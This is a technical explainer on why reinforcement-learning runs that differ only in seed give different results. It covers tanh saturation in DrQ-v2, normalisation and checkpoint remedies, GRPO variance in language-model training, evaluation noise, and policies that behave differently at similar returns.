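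The experiments used DrQ-v2, a version of DDPG that learns from images of the simulated robot instead of measurements of its joints. They covered five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite on which DrQ-v2's published results had varied most relative to the mean. On each task, 40 new agents trained for 1,000 episodes.

On the walker task, where a two-legged body has to walk, several runs had made no progress after 500 episodes, and most of those never improved. The remaining runs ended with similar scores. The mean score over all 40 runs was 769.1, with a standard deviation of 350.1. Both figures would be roughly the same if about a quarter of the runs had ended near 140 and the rest near 960.

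### Starting weights, environment and image features

Bjorck and colleagues found little evidence that unlucky starting weights explain why some runs fail. Nagarajan and colleagues had varied the starting weights while fixing the other random draws. Bjorck and colleagues instead created ten combinations of starting weights and initial random experience for each of five tasks, and started two runs from each, with all other random draws independent. If the starting point explained half of the variance between runs, the scores of paired runs would have a correlation of about 0.5. The measured correlations were close to zero. Ten pairs can't rule out a moderate effect on any one task, since the 95% interval around a correlation of zero extends to about ±0.63, but the result was similar on all five.

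Some runs might also fail because the tasks are too unforgiving, so that an agent gets no reward unless it happens to find exactly the right behaviour. To check this, Bjorck and colleagues took ten trained walker policies and replaced a growing share of their actions with random ones. The return fell gradually, and the other tasks gave similar results. This makes it unlikely that a few wrong actions ruin a run. It is weaker evidence about how hard a good policy is to find, because the test starts from policies that already work.

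A third explanation applies only to agents that learn from images. An agent that can't yet interpret its images can't act sensibly, so it collects poor images to learn from. If this causes the failures, copying the image-processing layers from a fairly successful run should help. So should adding self-supervised learning early in training, which trains the network to interpret images without using rewards. Over ten runs per task, the average standard deviation was 181.0 for the unmodified agent, 174.2 with copied layers, and 219.5 or 174.1 with self-supervised learning, depending on how long it lasted. Neither remedy eliminated the failures on walker.

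### Saturated outputs

The failed walker runs did have one thing in common. For each joint, the policy network computes a number x and turns it into an action with tanh, an S-shaped function whose values always lie between −1 and 1. In the failed runs, the average size of the actions stayed close to 1 throughout training, so the robot was driving its joints at almost full force all the time. For that to happen x must be large, in either direction, and tanh is nearly flat there. Its slope is 1 − tanh²(x):

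| x | Action, tanh(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.0099 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.00018 |

The slope matters because DDPG-type algorithms train the policy through the critic. The gradient for a weight θ of the policy network is a product of three factors:

(change in value per change in action) × (1 − tanh²(x)) × (change in x per change in θ)

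Suppose the critic's estimates correctly favour a weaker push. At x = 0 the middle factor is 1, so the weights receive the full correction. At x = 5 the correction is about 5,500 times smaller. Above about x = 9, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh(x) to exactly 1, so the computed gradient is zero. The output is then called saturated, and the gradient is called vanished.

Exploration doesn't solve the problem, because DrQ-v2 adds its noise after tanh. The robot does try weaker pushes, and it collected some reward from the start in the runs that Bjorck and colleagues plotted. The critic can learn from this experience, but the policy hardly changes.

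All the walker runs seem to have started out saturated. Most escaped, some of them late, so whether a run succeeds depends on whether it escapes in time. Small chance events during training may decide this, which would explain why runs with the same starting weights had unrelated scores, but the experiments don't identify what lets a run escape.

### Keeping the outputs small

If saturation causes the failures, keeping x small should prevent them. The simplest method that Bjorck and colleagues tried is penultimate normalisation. The last layer of the policy network computes x as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, called the penultimate features. Normalisation divides the vector of these features by its length, so that it always has length 1.

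Suppose two features are 30 and 40, and both output weights are 0.5. Without normalisation, x is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 35, and the gradient is zero. Normalisation divides each feature by the length of the feature vector, √(30² + 40²) = 50, which gives 0.6 and 0.8. Now x is 0.7, where the slope of tanh is 0.63. Large features can no longer saturate the output, though large output weights still could.

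An alternative is to add a penalty of λx² to the error that training minimises. Bjorck and colleagues set λ to one millionth, so at x = 10 the penalty pulls x towards zero with a gradient of only 0.00002. This is enough to move the weights because it is steady, the ordinary gradient there is practically zero, and the optimiser they used, Adam, scales its steps to the size of recent gradients. At x = 1, the ordinary gradient is usually far larger than the penalty's.

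They compared these and several other changes, with ten runs per task:

| Change to the agent | Mean score, five tasks | Average standard deviation | Standard deviation on walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 404.8 | 181.0 | 350.1 |
| Penalty on large x | 468.4 | 100.3 | 15.4 |
| Penultimate normalisation, policy only | 477.9 | 84.1 | 8.0 |
| Penultimate normalisation, policy and critic | 568.2 | 92.3 | 7.0 |
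| Layer normalisation | 507.1 | 141.7 | 13.5 |
| Direct limit on x | 437.6 | 85.2 | 17.2 |
| Learning rate that starts at zero | 384.1 | 168.5 | 423.4 |
| Cap on gradient size (1) | 350.7 | 187.5 | 425.3 |
| Smaller starting weights in the last layer | 278.5 | 199.3 | 444.0 |
| Spectral normalisation | 279.1 | 105.2 | 128.0 |

The walker column is good evidence that saturation causes the failures there. Five different ways of limiting x reduced the standard deviation from 350 to below 20. General remedies for unstable training, such as capping the gradients, did not reduce it. Smaller starting weights didn't help either, presumably because x can grow again once training begins. Differences between the successful methods are less certain, because with ten runs the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value.

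Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, lowered the average standard deviation mainly by making the agent perform worse. Limiting x directly also narrowed the spread, but the mean score on acrobot fell from 122.0 to 13.3.

Normalising the critic raised the mean score further. On a target-reaching task, the critic's value estimates fluctuated early in training without normalisation but rose steadily with it. Bjorck and colleagues suggest that the policy learns better from stable estimates.

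For their main comparison they combined penultimate normalisation in both networks, the penalty, and self-supervised learning during the first 10,000 steps. These are the results of 40 runs per task:

| Task | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 122.0 | 227.7 | 76.0 | 59.0 |
| Finger turn | 278.6 | 653.5 | 221.2 | 183.1 |
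| Hopper | 176.2 | 231.1 | 90.3 | 40.8 |
| Reacher | 678.0 | 893.4 | 167.3 | 120.0 |
| Walker | 769.1 | 964.2 | 350.1 | 6.2 |
| Average | 404.8 | 594.0 | 181.0 | 81.8 |

Walker accounts for about 70% of the drop in the average standard deviation. On the other four tasks, the average standard deviation fell by 27%, from 138.7 to 100.7. Their means also rose, so the spread relative to the mean fell by 46% to 66% on each task. The combination helped on all five tasks, but it came close to removing the variation only on walker.

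The modified agent also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. At three times the usual rate on walker, the original agent averaged 330.2 and the modified one 962.2. At 30 times the usual rate, the original averaged 25.5 and the modified one 960.1. The original agent's standard deviation at that rate was only 6.4, because nearly all its runs failed.

Each of these changes takes a few lines of code, and normalisation adds almost no computation. Bjorck and colleagues had developed them on the same five tasks, so they also tested the combination on 16 others, with ten runs each. Over all 21 tasks, the mean score rose, and the average standard deviation fell by more than half. Scores fell on two tasks, cheetah run and quadruped walk. Raising the learning rate tenfold improved both, so users may have to retune the agent after adding the changes.

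### Tasks with rare rewards

Four of the five tasks on which the modified agent still varied most rarely give rewards. Bjorck and colleagues traced part of this variation to the critics. DrQ-v2 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, a method called clipped double Q-learning, because bootstrapped values tend to be too high.

When rewards are rare, basing the training target on the lower of two critics' estimates can keep both estimates at zero. Suppose one critic outputs 0 for every state and the other outputs 8 for a state close to the goal. If there is no immediate reward, the target for both critics is 0, and training pulls the better critic down to 0 as well. If the target used the average of the two estimates, it would be about 4, and both critics would move towards a positive value.

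Bjorck and colleagues trained the critics on the average of the two estimates but kept the lower estimate for training the policy. On the four tasks, with ten runs each, the mean score rose from 689.7 to 787.8 and the average standard deviation fell from 248.2 to 143.2. Using the average for the policy as well reduced the mean score to 505.4, so using the lower estimate is still useful there.

On pendulum swing-up, the change raised the standard deviation from 283.5 to 318.6. Adding self-supervised learning throughout training reduced it to 24.2, but this requires extra computation at every update. With both changes, the average standard deviation over all 21 tasks was less than a third of the original agent's.

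### Fewer runs per comparison

For researchers, a smaller spread means cheaper experiments. A 10% improvement on the original agent's walker score is 76.9 points. By the sample-size rule, detecting it takes

15.7 · (350.1 / 76.9)² ≈ 325

runs of each algorithm. The modified agent has no room for a 10% improvement, since the maximum score is 1,000, but about seven runs would detect an improvement of 1%.

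The rule assumes that scores are roughly normal and that both algorithms have the same standard deviation. The original walker scores fit neither assumption well. With hundreds of runs, the shape of the score distribution matters little, because averages of that many scores are close to normal. But a method that raises the mean by preventing failures also reduces the standard deviation. The comparison would then need about 270 runs instead of 325.

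The figure of seven runs depends much more on the assumption. A standard deviation of 6.2 implies that none of the 40 modified agents failed, but the 95% interval for the failure rate extends to about 9%. If the true rate were 5%, seven runs would include at least one failure 30% of the time, and a single failure would outweigh a difference of 1%.

### Normalisation in PPO and SAC

DrQ-v2 is only one algorithm, and Bjorck and colleagues expected the best remedy to depend on the algorithm. They had tested only agents with a tanh output, on a single set of tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood later tried penultimate normalisation, layer normalisation and the two together on PPO and SAC. They otherwise kept their usual setup, in which agents learn from measurements instead of images.

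For each task, Tanaka and Mahmood compared the min-max IPR-90 and the median with and without normalisation. For PPO, normalisation generally narrowed the spread or raised the scores, and using both normalisation methods together worked best. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew. They kept the default hyperparameters, so they don't rule out that normalisation would help SAC after retuning.

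SAC may need the remedy less, because its bonus for random actions discourages saturated outputs, which produce almost the same action every time. Another difference is that PPO's hidden layers used tanh, which can saturate in the same way as an output, while SAC's used a function that doesn't flatten out for large positive inputs. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters, if either does. Normalisation is easy to try with other algorithms, but the results on walker don't guarantee that it will help.

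### Penalising uneven value estimates

The modified PPO in "Moments Matter" addresses the sudden drops in return that a single update can cause. Jabs and colleagues replaced the critic's single estimate with 51 numbers that describe a whole distribution of possible returns. From this distribution they calculated its skewness, which measures how lopsided it is, or its kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are:

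skewness = E[(Z − μ)³] / σ³

kurtosis = E[(Z − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here Z is the return, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation. If an agent gets a return of 800 in 99% of cases and 0 in the remaining 1%, the skewness is −9.8 and the kurtosis is 98, compared with 0 and 3 for a normal distribution. The program multiplies one of the two measures by a fixed weight and subtracts the result from the advantage before each update.

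The table compares the standard deviation of returns after a single update, averaged over ten seeds:

| Task | PPO | Distribution only | With skewness penalty | With kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 94 | 98 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 313 | 288 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 234 | 142 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 1,246 | 227 | 196 |

On Walker2D, the kurtosis penalty cut the spread by 75% at a similar return, while estimating the distribution without a penalty widened the spread. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO was the most stable.

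The reason for the improvement is unclear. As written in the paper, the penalty depends only on the state, so it lowers the advantages of all actions in that state equally. In a basic policy-gradient method, this doesn't change the average update, because the action probabilities must add up to 1 and so can't all fall together. Any effect must come from noise in individual updates or from other parts of PPO, such as its limit on how far probabilities can move. The skewness penalty also has an unexpected sign. In the example above, subtracting a negative skewness would raise the advantage in a state with a small risk of disaster.

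The method adds a larger critic and a penalty weight to tune. It takes less computation than Rahn and colleagues' approach of testing each proposed update in simulation, and with the kurtosis penalty it narrowed the spread on three of the four tasks. But the table only shows what one more update does to a finished policy, not whether ten separately trained agents would be more alike.

### Keeping the best checkpoint

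A simpler protection against a late drop is to keep the best policy the run has produced so far. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for PPO on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 seeds each. To measure how good the policies actually were, they ran each one from 500 starting states.

They measured how far the latest policy had fallen below the best one by

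(best − latest) / (best − average so far)

If the best policy scores 1,000, the latest 700 and the average policy so far 400, the measure is (1,000 − 700) / (1,000 − 400) = 0.5. If the latest policy is worse than the average, the measure is 1. The median ranged from 0.02 on a lunar-landing task to 0.44 on Walker2d.

The usual practice is to keep the last policy. Some software keeps the policy with the best average return over recent training episodes, but this worked little better, partly because the average mixes episodes from several successive policies. The most reliable method was to interrupt training at intervals, test the current policy on five new episodes, and keep the policy with the best result. This found a better policy than the last one in about two thirds of comparisons. Excluding ties, it did so at least 95% of the time when the measure above was at least 0.25.

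Testing took about 20% as many time steps as learning, which is hard to justify on tasks where the last policy is nearly always the best. Echevarrieta and colleagues also chose the number of test episodes and the testing budget by their results on these seven tasks, so the advantage may be smaller on others. The chosen policy also needs a new test before anyone reports its score, because selecting the policy with the highest test result biases that result upwards.

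Tracking can reduce the run-to-run variance caused by stopping at a bad moment. It can't help a run that never learned, such as a saturated walker, because there is no good checkpoint to keep.

### Training several agents

Someone who needs one working agent can train several and keep the best. If each run fails independently with probability f, all k runs fail with probability f^k. At a failure rate of 30%, two runs both fail 9% of the time, three runs all fail 2.7% of the time, and four runs 0.8% of the time. The number of runs needed for at least a 99% chance of one success rises steeply with the failure rate:

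| Failure rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 30% | 4 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 80% | 21 |

Three runs use three times as much computation as one, though they take no longer if enough machines are available. Training the agents one after another and stopping at the first success uses less computation, averaging 1.43 runs at a 30% failure rate. If failures are recognisable halfway through training, as most were on walker, stopping those runs early reduces the average to about 1.2 full runs, at the risk of discarding an agent that would have learned late.

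The calculation depends on an accurate failure rate, and Irpan's 30% came from only ten runs. With so few runs, the chance that three new runs all fail could be as low as 0.03% or as high as 27%. The calculation also assumes that runs fail independently, but a bug or an unsuitable learning rate can make every run fail, however many there are.

When the scores don't split clearly into successes and failures, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, if the scores are normally distributed and the tests are accurate enough to identify the best run. Ten runs take more than three times as much compute as three and add only another 0.7 standard deviations. As with checkpoints, the selected run needs a new test. That test should also measure whatever matters in use, because agents with the same return can behave very differently, as Jabs and colleagues point out.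 For example, two walking robots may score equally well in simulation while only one has a gait that would work on a real machine.

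## Run-to-run variance when language models are trained by reinforcement learning

The simulated robots in the previous sections start every run with random weights and no skill. A language model is already highly skilled when reinforcement learning begins, because it has been pretrained on large amounts of text and usually given supervised training on worked examples. Every run starts from the same copy of this network, so differences in starting weights, which had the largest measured effect in the Breakout experiment, are no longer a source of variance.

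The seed still determines the order of the training prompts and the answers that the model samples during training. Some researchers freeze the pretrained network and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The seed then also sets the adapter's starting weights, though in the usual design the adapter doesn't affect the output until training begins.

### Learning from groups of answers

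Many recent studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO without a value network. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a program scores them. The score often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a final number is correct. The advantage of answer i compares its reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

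Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Luck therefore affects which hard questions a run learns from. A model that answers a question correctly 5% of the time has a 34% chance of producing a useful group of eight answers. At 1%, the chance is 8%. An early success makes later ones more likely, so two runs can diverge much as the slot-machine learners did. But without a value network, errors don't pass from one estimate to another through bootstrapped targets.

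### Three runs that nearly agree

Results can be very close from run to run. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about two billion parameters to click on the right item in a screenshot. After a short supervised stage, they ran GRPO three times, for 1,000 steps each. The seed determined which 8,000 training prompts were drawn from a larger pool, their order, and the sampling of answers.

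| Test | Questions | Gap between best and worst run | The same in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out screenshots from the training source | 2,000 | 0.9 points | about 18 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,530 | 0.6 points | about 9 |
| OSWorld-G | 510 | 0.4 points | about 2 |

These figures are ranges. The range of three draws from a normal distribution averages 1.69 standard deviations, so the standard deviations here would be roughly 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 points.

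Li Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of seed can't explain why their best configuration beat models without reinforcement learning and models that had a longer supervised stage first. On the two outside tests, those gaps are larger than the ranges between seeds. But on the held-out screenshots, the model scored 76.5% both before and after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning gave it no lead there. The researchers ran three seeds for only the best configuration, so the spread of its competitors is unknown. One competitor, trained with a different teacher model in the supervised stage, trailed by 0.6 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, no more than the range between seeds.

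The three runs also shared one supervised stage, and repeating it for each run might have produced different starting models and a wider spread. Even so, the choice of checkpoint probably matters more than the seed. In another configuration, the score on OSWorld-G fell from 52.4% to 47.5% between steps 100 and 1,000 of a single run.

### Two starting models

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, compared two starting models built from the same seven-billion-parameter network, which can answer questions about images using one tool to zoom in and another to run Python code. The first, High, learned from 2,000 demonstrations, most of which used tools at least four times. The second, LF25, learned from 320 of these, mainly the ones with the most reasoning before each tool call. Each model then went through 32 GRPO updates on the same questions in the same order, so question order did not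 contribute to the spread.

The accuracies below, in percent, are for 6,431 test questions from five benchmarks:

| Starting model | Main run | Mean of three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 66.24 | 67.47 | 1.08 |
| LF25 | 69.75 | 69.58 | 0.19 |

LF25 led High by 3.51 points in the main runs. Averaged over three runs, the lead shrank to 2.11 points, because the main run was the worst of the three for High and the best of the three for LF25. The means and standard deviations imply that every LF25 run still beat every High run, but Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.08. A permutation test could not have given a p-value below 0.10, since six scores can form two groups of three in only 20 ways. Other results also support LF25, which led by 3.22 points when Hu and colleagues doubled the length of training and by 1.68 points with a different base network.

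Scores on single benchmarks varied more than the pooled score. On CharXiv, a set of 1,000 questions about scientific charts, High had a standard deviation of 3.36 points. LF25 led High by 7.0 points in the main runs and by 4.7 points over three runs, but High led by 0.4 points in the longer training runs.

High looks nearly six times as variable as LF25 overall, which would mean that the choice of demonstrations affects consistency as well as accuracy. Three runs can't establish that. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation from three runs extends from 0.52 to 6.3 times the measured value:

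| Starting model | Measured standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.08 | 0.56 to 6.8 |
| LF25 | 0.19 | 0.10 to 1.2 |

The intervals overlap, and an F-test comparing the two variances gives p of about 0.06. The close agreement between runs on OSWorld-G is also weak evidence of low variance, because a range of 0.4 points across three runs is compatible with a standard deviation anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3 points. The studies with 100 runs per task could describe the shape of a distribution, but three runs give only a very rough estimate of the spread and have a 73% chance of missing a failure that occurs in one run in ten.

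### A measured behaviour that changes sign

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to change how a model behaves, and measures of behaviour can vary much more from run to run than accuracy does. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), an eight-billion-parameter model follows a group conversation, writes out its reasoning, and then decides whether to speak or stay silent. The experiment tested whether the decision depends on the content of that reasoning.

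Removing the reasoning entirely would not answer this, because the model then speaks almost every time, so Mendi and Bent compared two other changes. One kept the first half of the reasoning and cut the rest. The other replaced the reasoning with neutral filler text of matching length. Before reinforcement learning, the first change altered 27.7% of decisions and the second 40.3%. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, is the dependence gap. A positive gap means that half of the real reasoning keeps the model closer to its original decisions than filler does.

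They then trained the model by GRPO with two rewards, three runs each. One reward counted only correct decisions. The other paid 30% extra for a correct decision if cutting the reasoning short would have changed it. These are the dependence gaps after training, in percentage points:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
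| With the bonus for dependence | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

With the first reward, the gap was negative in one run and positive in the other two, and each result was statistically significant on its own, with p-values of 0.020, 0.0015 and 0.00000025. These results are compatible because each test only assesses whether one particular trained model would show the same gap on more conversations. More runs are needed to learn what the reward does.

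A researcher with one run per reward could have found that the bonus helped, hurt or made no difference. Of the nine possible pairs of runs, six favour the bonus, two favour the plain reward, and one is a tie, with the apparent effect of the bonus ranging from −4.7 to +18.0 points. Over all six runs, the difference in means is 5.6 points with a standard error of about 5.5, so the experiment doesn't show that the bonus works.

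The three runs with the bonus agree more closely than the three with the plain reward. One possible reason is that the plain reward doesn't depend on how the model uses its reasoning, so it gives the runs no incentive to behave alike in that respect. But with three runs per reward, the difference in spread could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13).

### A spread of five points

The largest estimate of the standard deviation in accuracy between runs is about 0.05, or 5 percentage points. It comes from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of many training projects on one or a few GPUs. The guide's estimate, mentioned earlier, that a 2-point gain takes about a hundred runs to detect is calculated from this figure. The chapter that presents the figure doesn't give the task or the number of runs behind it, so its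 uncertainty is unknown.

Which published gains are believable depends on whether the true standard deviation is nearer 5 points or 1 point. A typical case is *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026), a system that searches the web and other sources to answer complex questions. Adding two signals to its GRPO reward raised its average score over three benchmarks by 3.0 points. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the sample-size rule gives 44 runs of each version to confirm such a gain. With the 1.08 points measured for High, it gives two, or perhaps four or five after allowing for the uncertainty of small samples. An average over three benchmarks should vary less than a score on one of them, but how much less depends on whether runs that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

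Several differences could account for the gap between these estimates. The runs in *PRIOR* had only 32 updates at a low learning rate, which gives models little time to diverge, and the test had thousands of questions. Chance can affect results more when training is longer and tasks have many steps. No experiment here varies these factors one at a time, so a researcher with a new task can't safely assume that a standard deviation measured on another task will apply.

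Verma also reports that the spread depends on the numerical format of the network's weights. Runs with 4-bit weights had about a third of the standard deviation of runs with 16-bit weights, which reduced the runs needed for one comparison from 56 to about seven. This would be an easy improvement if it can be replicated, but estimates of spread are imprecise, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of runs. With three runs of each format, a ratio of three or more in either direction would occur by chance 20% of the time even if the true spreads were equal.

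### Noise from sampled answers

Part of the spread between runs may come from testing the finished models rather than from training them. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and normally draws each one at random from a probability distribution, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, just as a trained Atari agent's score varies from game to game.

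If the model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and the test has N questions with one answer each, the variance of its score is

(1/N²) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Questions that the model always or never gets right add nothing to this sum. The noise is greatest when every pᵢ is 0.5. In that case the standard deviation of the score, in percentage points, is:

| Questions in the test | One answer per question | Average of 16 answers per question |
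|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

On a test of 100 such questions, random sampling of answers alone produces a standard deviation of 5 points, as large as Verma's figure for separate training runs. The scores of two identical models would then typically differ by about 7 points (5 × √2). Verma warns against using this testing noise in the sample-size rule in place of the spread between runs, but the measured scores of separate runs include both unless the test involves no sampling. Researchers can separate the two by testing each model several times to estimate the variance from testing, then subtracting it from the total variance, as with test episodes in games.

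Researchers can avoid sampling at test time by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. To check that this made results repeatable, Li Chen and colleagues tested one model three times on different GPUs. Each time, it answered 278 of 510 questions correctly on OSWorld-G and 852 of 1,530 on ScreenSpot-Pro. The differences between their three seeds therefore came from training alone.

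Greedy decoding gives a repeatable score, but that score may not match how the model performs in normal use. One model that Verma trained scored 16.7 points higher than its starting model with greedy decoding. When both models could reason at length before answering, it scored 23.6 points lower, averaged over four seeds. More training runs would not resolve this reversal, because the two tests measure different things.

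A third kind of noise comes from the choice of test questions. When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% interval for accuracy on all questions of that kind is about ±16 points with 36 test questions and ±4.4 with 500. In Verma's project, one checkpoint of a search agent scored 66.7% on a set of 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500. The team had been choosing checkpoints by their scores on the small test, which favours checkpoints that scored well by luck. When two models answer the same questions, some of this noise cancels out of the difference between their scores, since a hard set lowers both.

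Two evaluations of another of the team's checkpoints gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, even though both used 500 questions per dataset. With that many questions, chance in the choice of questions would rarely produce a 7.7-point gap, so the two procedures probably differed in some way that Verma has not yet identified.

### One attempt or sixty-four

Researchers often report two scores for the same model. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is. For a question that the model gets right with probability p,

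pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 and pass@64 are sensitive to different changes between training runs. If one run raises the success rate on a question from 5% to 50%, pass@1 for that question rises by 45 points, but pass@64 rises by only 4, because 64 attempts at 5% already succeed 96% of the time. If another run lowers the success rate on a rarely solved question from 2% to zero, pass@1 for that question falls by 2 points and pass@64 by 73. The ranking of two methods can therefore change with the seed under one score but not the other.

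Verma found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by about 2 points and lowered pass@64 by about 3, and concluded that training had made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. This is plausible because GRPO reinforces answers that already succeed fairly often and seldom gets a signal from rare ones. But if pass@1 varies between runs by the 5 points Verma reports elsewhere, a few runs could not confirm a 2-point rise. The spread of pass@64 needs to be measured separately, because the standard deviation of one score is a poor guide to that of the other.

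## What run-to-run variance says about predictability

When Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO 100 times on pendulum-swingup, about 30 of the runs failed. Another run would have roughly the same 30% risk of failure, and its outcome can't be known beforehand. Run-to-run variance measures this uncertainty about which policy a configuration will produce. Deterministic software doesn't remove it, because repeating a run with an old seed doesn't show how a run with a new seed will turn out.

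### Before and after training

Once training ends, the weights no longer change and the owner can test the policy directly. A few episodes will usually show whether a pendulum agent has learned to balance. If it has, the 30 other runs that failed don't mean it will fail in 30% of its own episodes. Its failure rate depends on its own weights and the conditions it meets. If it succeeds in all of 100 independent test episodes, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0 to 3.6%.

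Runs that differ only in seed can also agree closely while each policy's results vary from one attempt to the next. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) trained robot controllers from fixed datasets, then trained 28 more agents with new seeds. For about 90% of the new agents, the score changed by less than 2%, and the largest change was 6%. On a reaching task, three seeds of one algorithm scored 0.935, 0.920 and 0.919, each averaged over 12 attempts. The standard deviation between attempts was about 0.03 to 0.07, so scores varied more between attempts than the averages did between seeds.

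A method's results can vary widely both between training seeds and between repeated tests of one checkpoint. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) separates these two spreads for four methods that teach a low-cost robot arm by imitation. Diffusion Policy was the least repeatable in both respects. For another method, π0.5, the tests detected no difference between models trained with different seeds. These robots learned from human demonstrations instead of rewards, but the distinction applies equally to reinforcement learning.

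A policy's test scores don't show how it will act in unfamiliar situations, and neither do the scores of policies from other training runs. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), researchers trained several policies to imitate the same expert and verified that they behaved identically in the original task, although their networks differed internally. Run-to-run variance on that task was therefore zero. When conditions changed, a combination of these policies could outperform the individual ones, so the policies must have chosen different actions in the new conditions.

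### The researcher and the deployer

A researcher evaluating an algorithm wants to know what will happen when other people run it, and so needs the whole distribution of results, including the failures. Someone who trains several agents and deploys one can discard the failures, but needs to know the chance that a run produces a good agent and needs a test to identify one.

The two requirements are connected. Suppose a test passes 95% of good agents but also 10% of bad ones. The table shows the probability that an agent is good after it passes, for two shares of good runs:

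| Share of runs that produce a good agent | After one pass | After two independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 70% | 96% |

With a 20% share, nearly a third of the agents that pass once are bad. The sibling runs show how common bad agents are, so they matter to the deployer when there are few test results and matter less as testing continues. But a second pass helps only if bad agents pass by luck, because an agent with a defect the test can't detect will pass every time.

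*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a defect. The researchers trained policies in simulation to insert a peg into a hole, for later use on a real robot. With some seeds, the policy learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but required precise timing and an accurate gripper, so it was prone to fail on the real robot. Running more episodes in the same simulation would not have revealed the problem.

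The researchers therefore trained several policies with different seeds and measured how often each succeeded when random noise disturbed its actions. They deployed the policy with the highest success rate under noise, and found that this rate correlated well with performance on the real robot. The noise test favours policies with some margin for error, which the ordinary success rate doesn't measure.

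Retraining an agent makes its behaviour uncertain again. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this complicates reward design and debugging, because a change in behaviour may come from the new run instead of the new reward. Also, if one agent passes a safety test, its replacement may still fail, even if both come from the same configuration.

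### Different behaviour at similar returns

An agent's return doesn't fully describe its behaviour. In the MuJoCo task Swimmer, a simulated body has to propel itself through a water-like fluid. Henderson and colleagues found that an agent can curl up and flail without really swimming and still earn about 130. Of the four algorithms they tested, only TRPO averaged more than this over five runs, with 214. PPO averaged 107, ACKTR 50 and DDPG 31. A learning curve that rises to 130 therefore looks like success, and they discovered the problem only from videos of the agents.

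Hopper has a similar loophole. The agent receives a bonus for every time step it stays upright, so it can earn about 1,000 points by surviving all 1,000 steps without going anywhere, as DDPG learned to do. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers show demonstrations of the learned behaviour as well as returns.

Even agents that do what the designer wanted can do it in different ways. Hussing and colleagues trained ten agents per task on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using two variants of SAC. One adds layer normalisation. The other, MAD-SAC, also trains its critics on experience generated by a learned model of the environment.

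To compare two policies, they measured the KL divergence between the action probabilities that the policies give in the same state. It is zero if the probabilities are identical. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, it is

d² / (2σ²)

so a divergence of 1 means that the typical actions are about 1.4 standard deviations apart. Hussing and colleagues used a symmetric version, averaged over pairs of runs and over states that the trained agents visit.

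Both algorithms earned high returns, but the divergence between runs was very large. Three MAD-SAC agents started the cheetah-run task from the same position, but one began with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump. The divergence figures are averages over all pairs of runs, so some of the difference may come from pairs with unequal returns.

The choice of states also affects the comparison. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) compared two agents trained with different seeds on CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. On 10,000 states, half from each agent's episodes, the agents chose the same action 51.38% of the time. Always predicting the more common action in each agent's episodes would have been right 51.32% of the time.

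This agreement rate is similar to that of two coin flips because each agent pushed left and right about equally often in its own episodes, but almost always in one direction in states from the other agent's episodes. In those states, one agent pushed in one direction 4,994 times out of 5,000, and the other pushed in the opposite direction all 5,000 times. Each agent may rarely have reached such states itself, so a low agreement rate can exaggerate how differently two agents behave when each acts alone.

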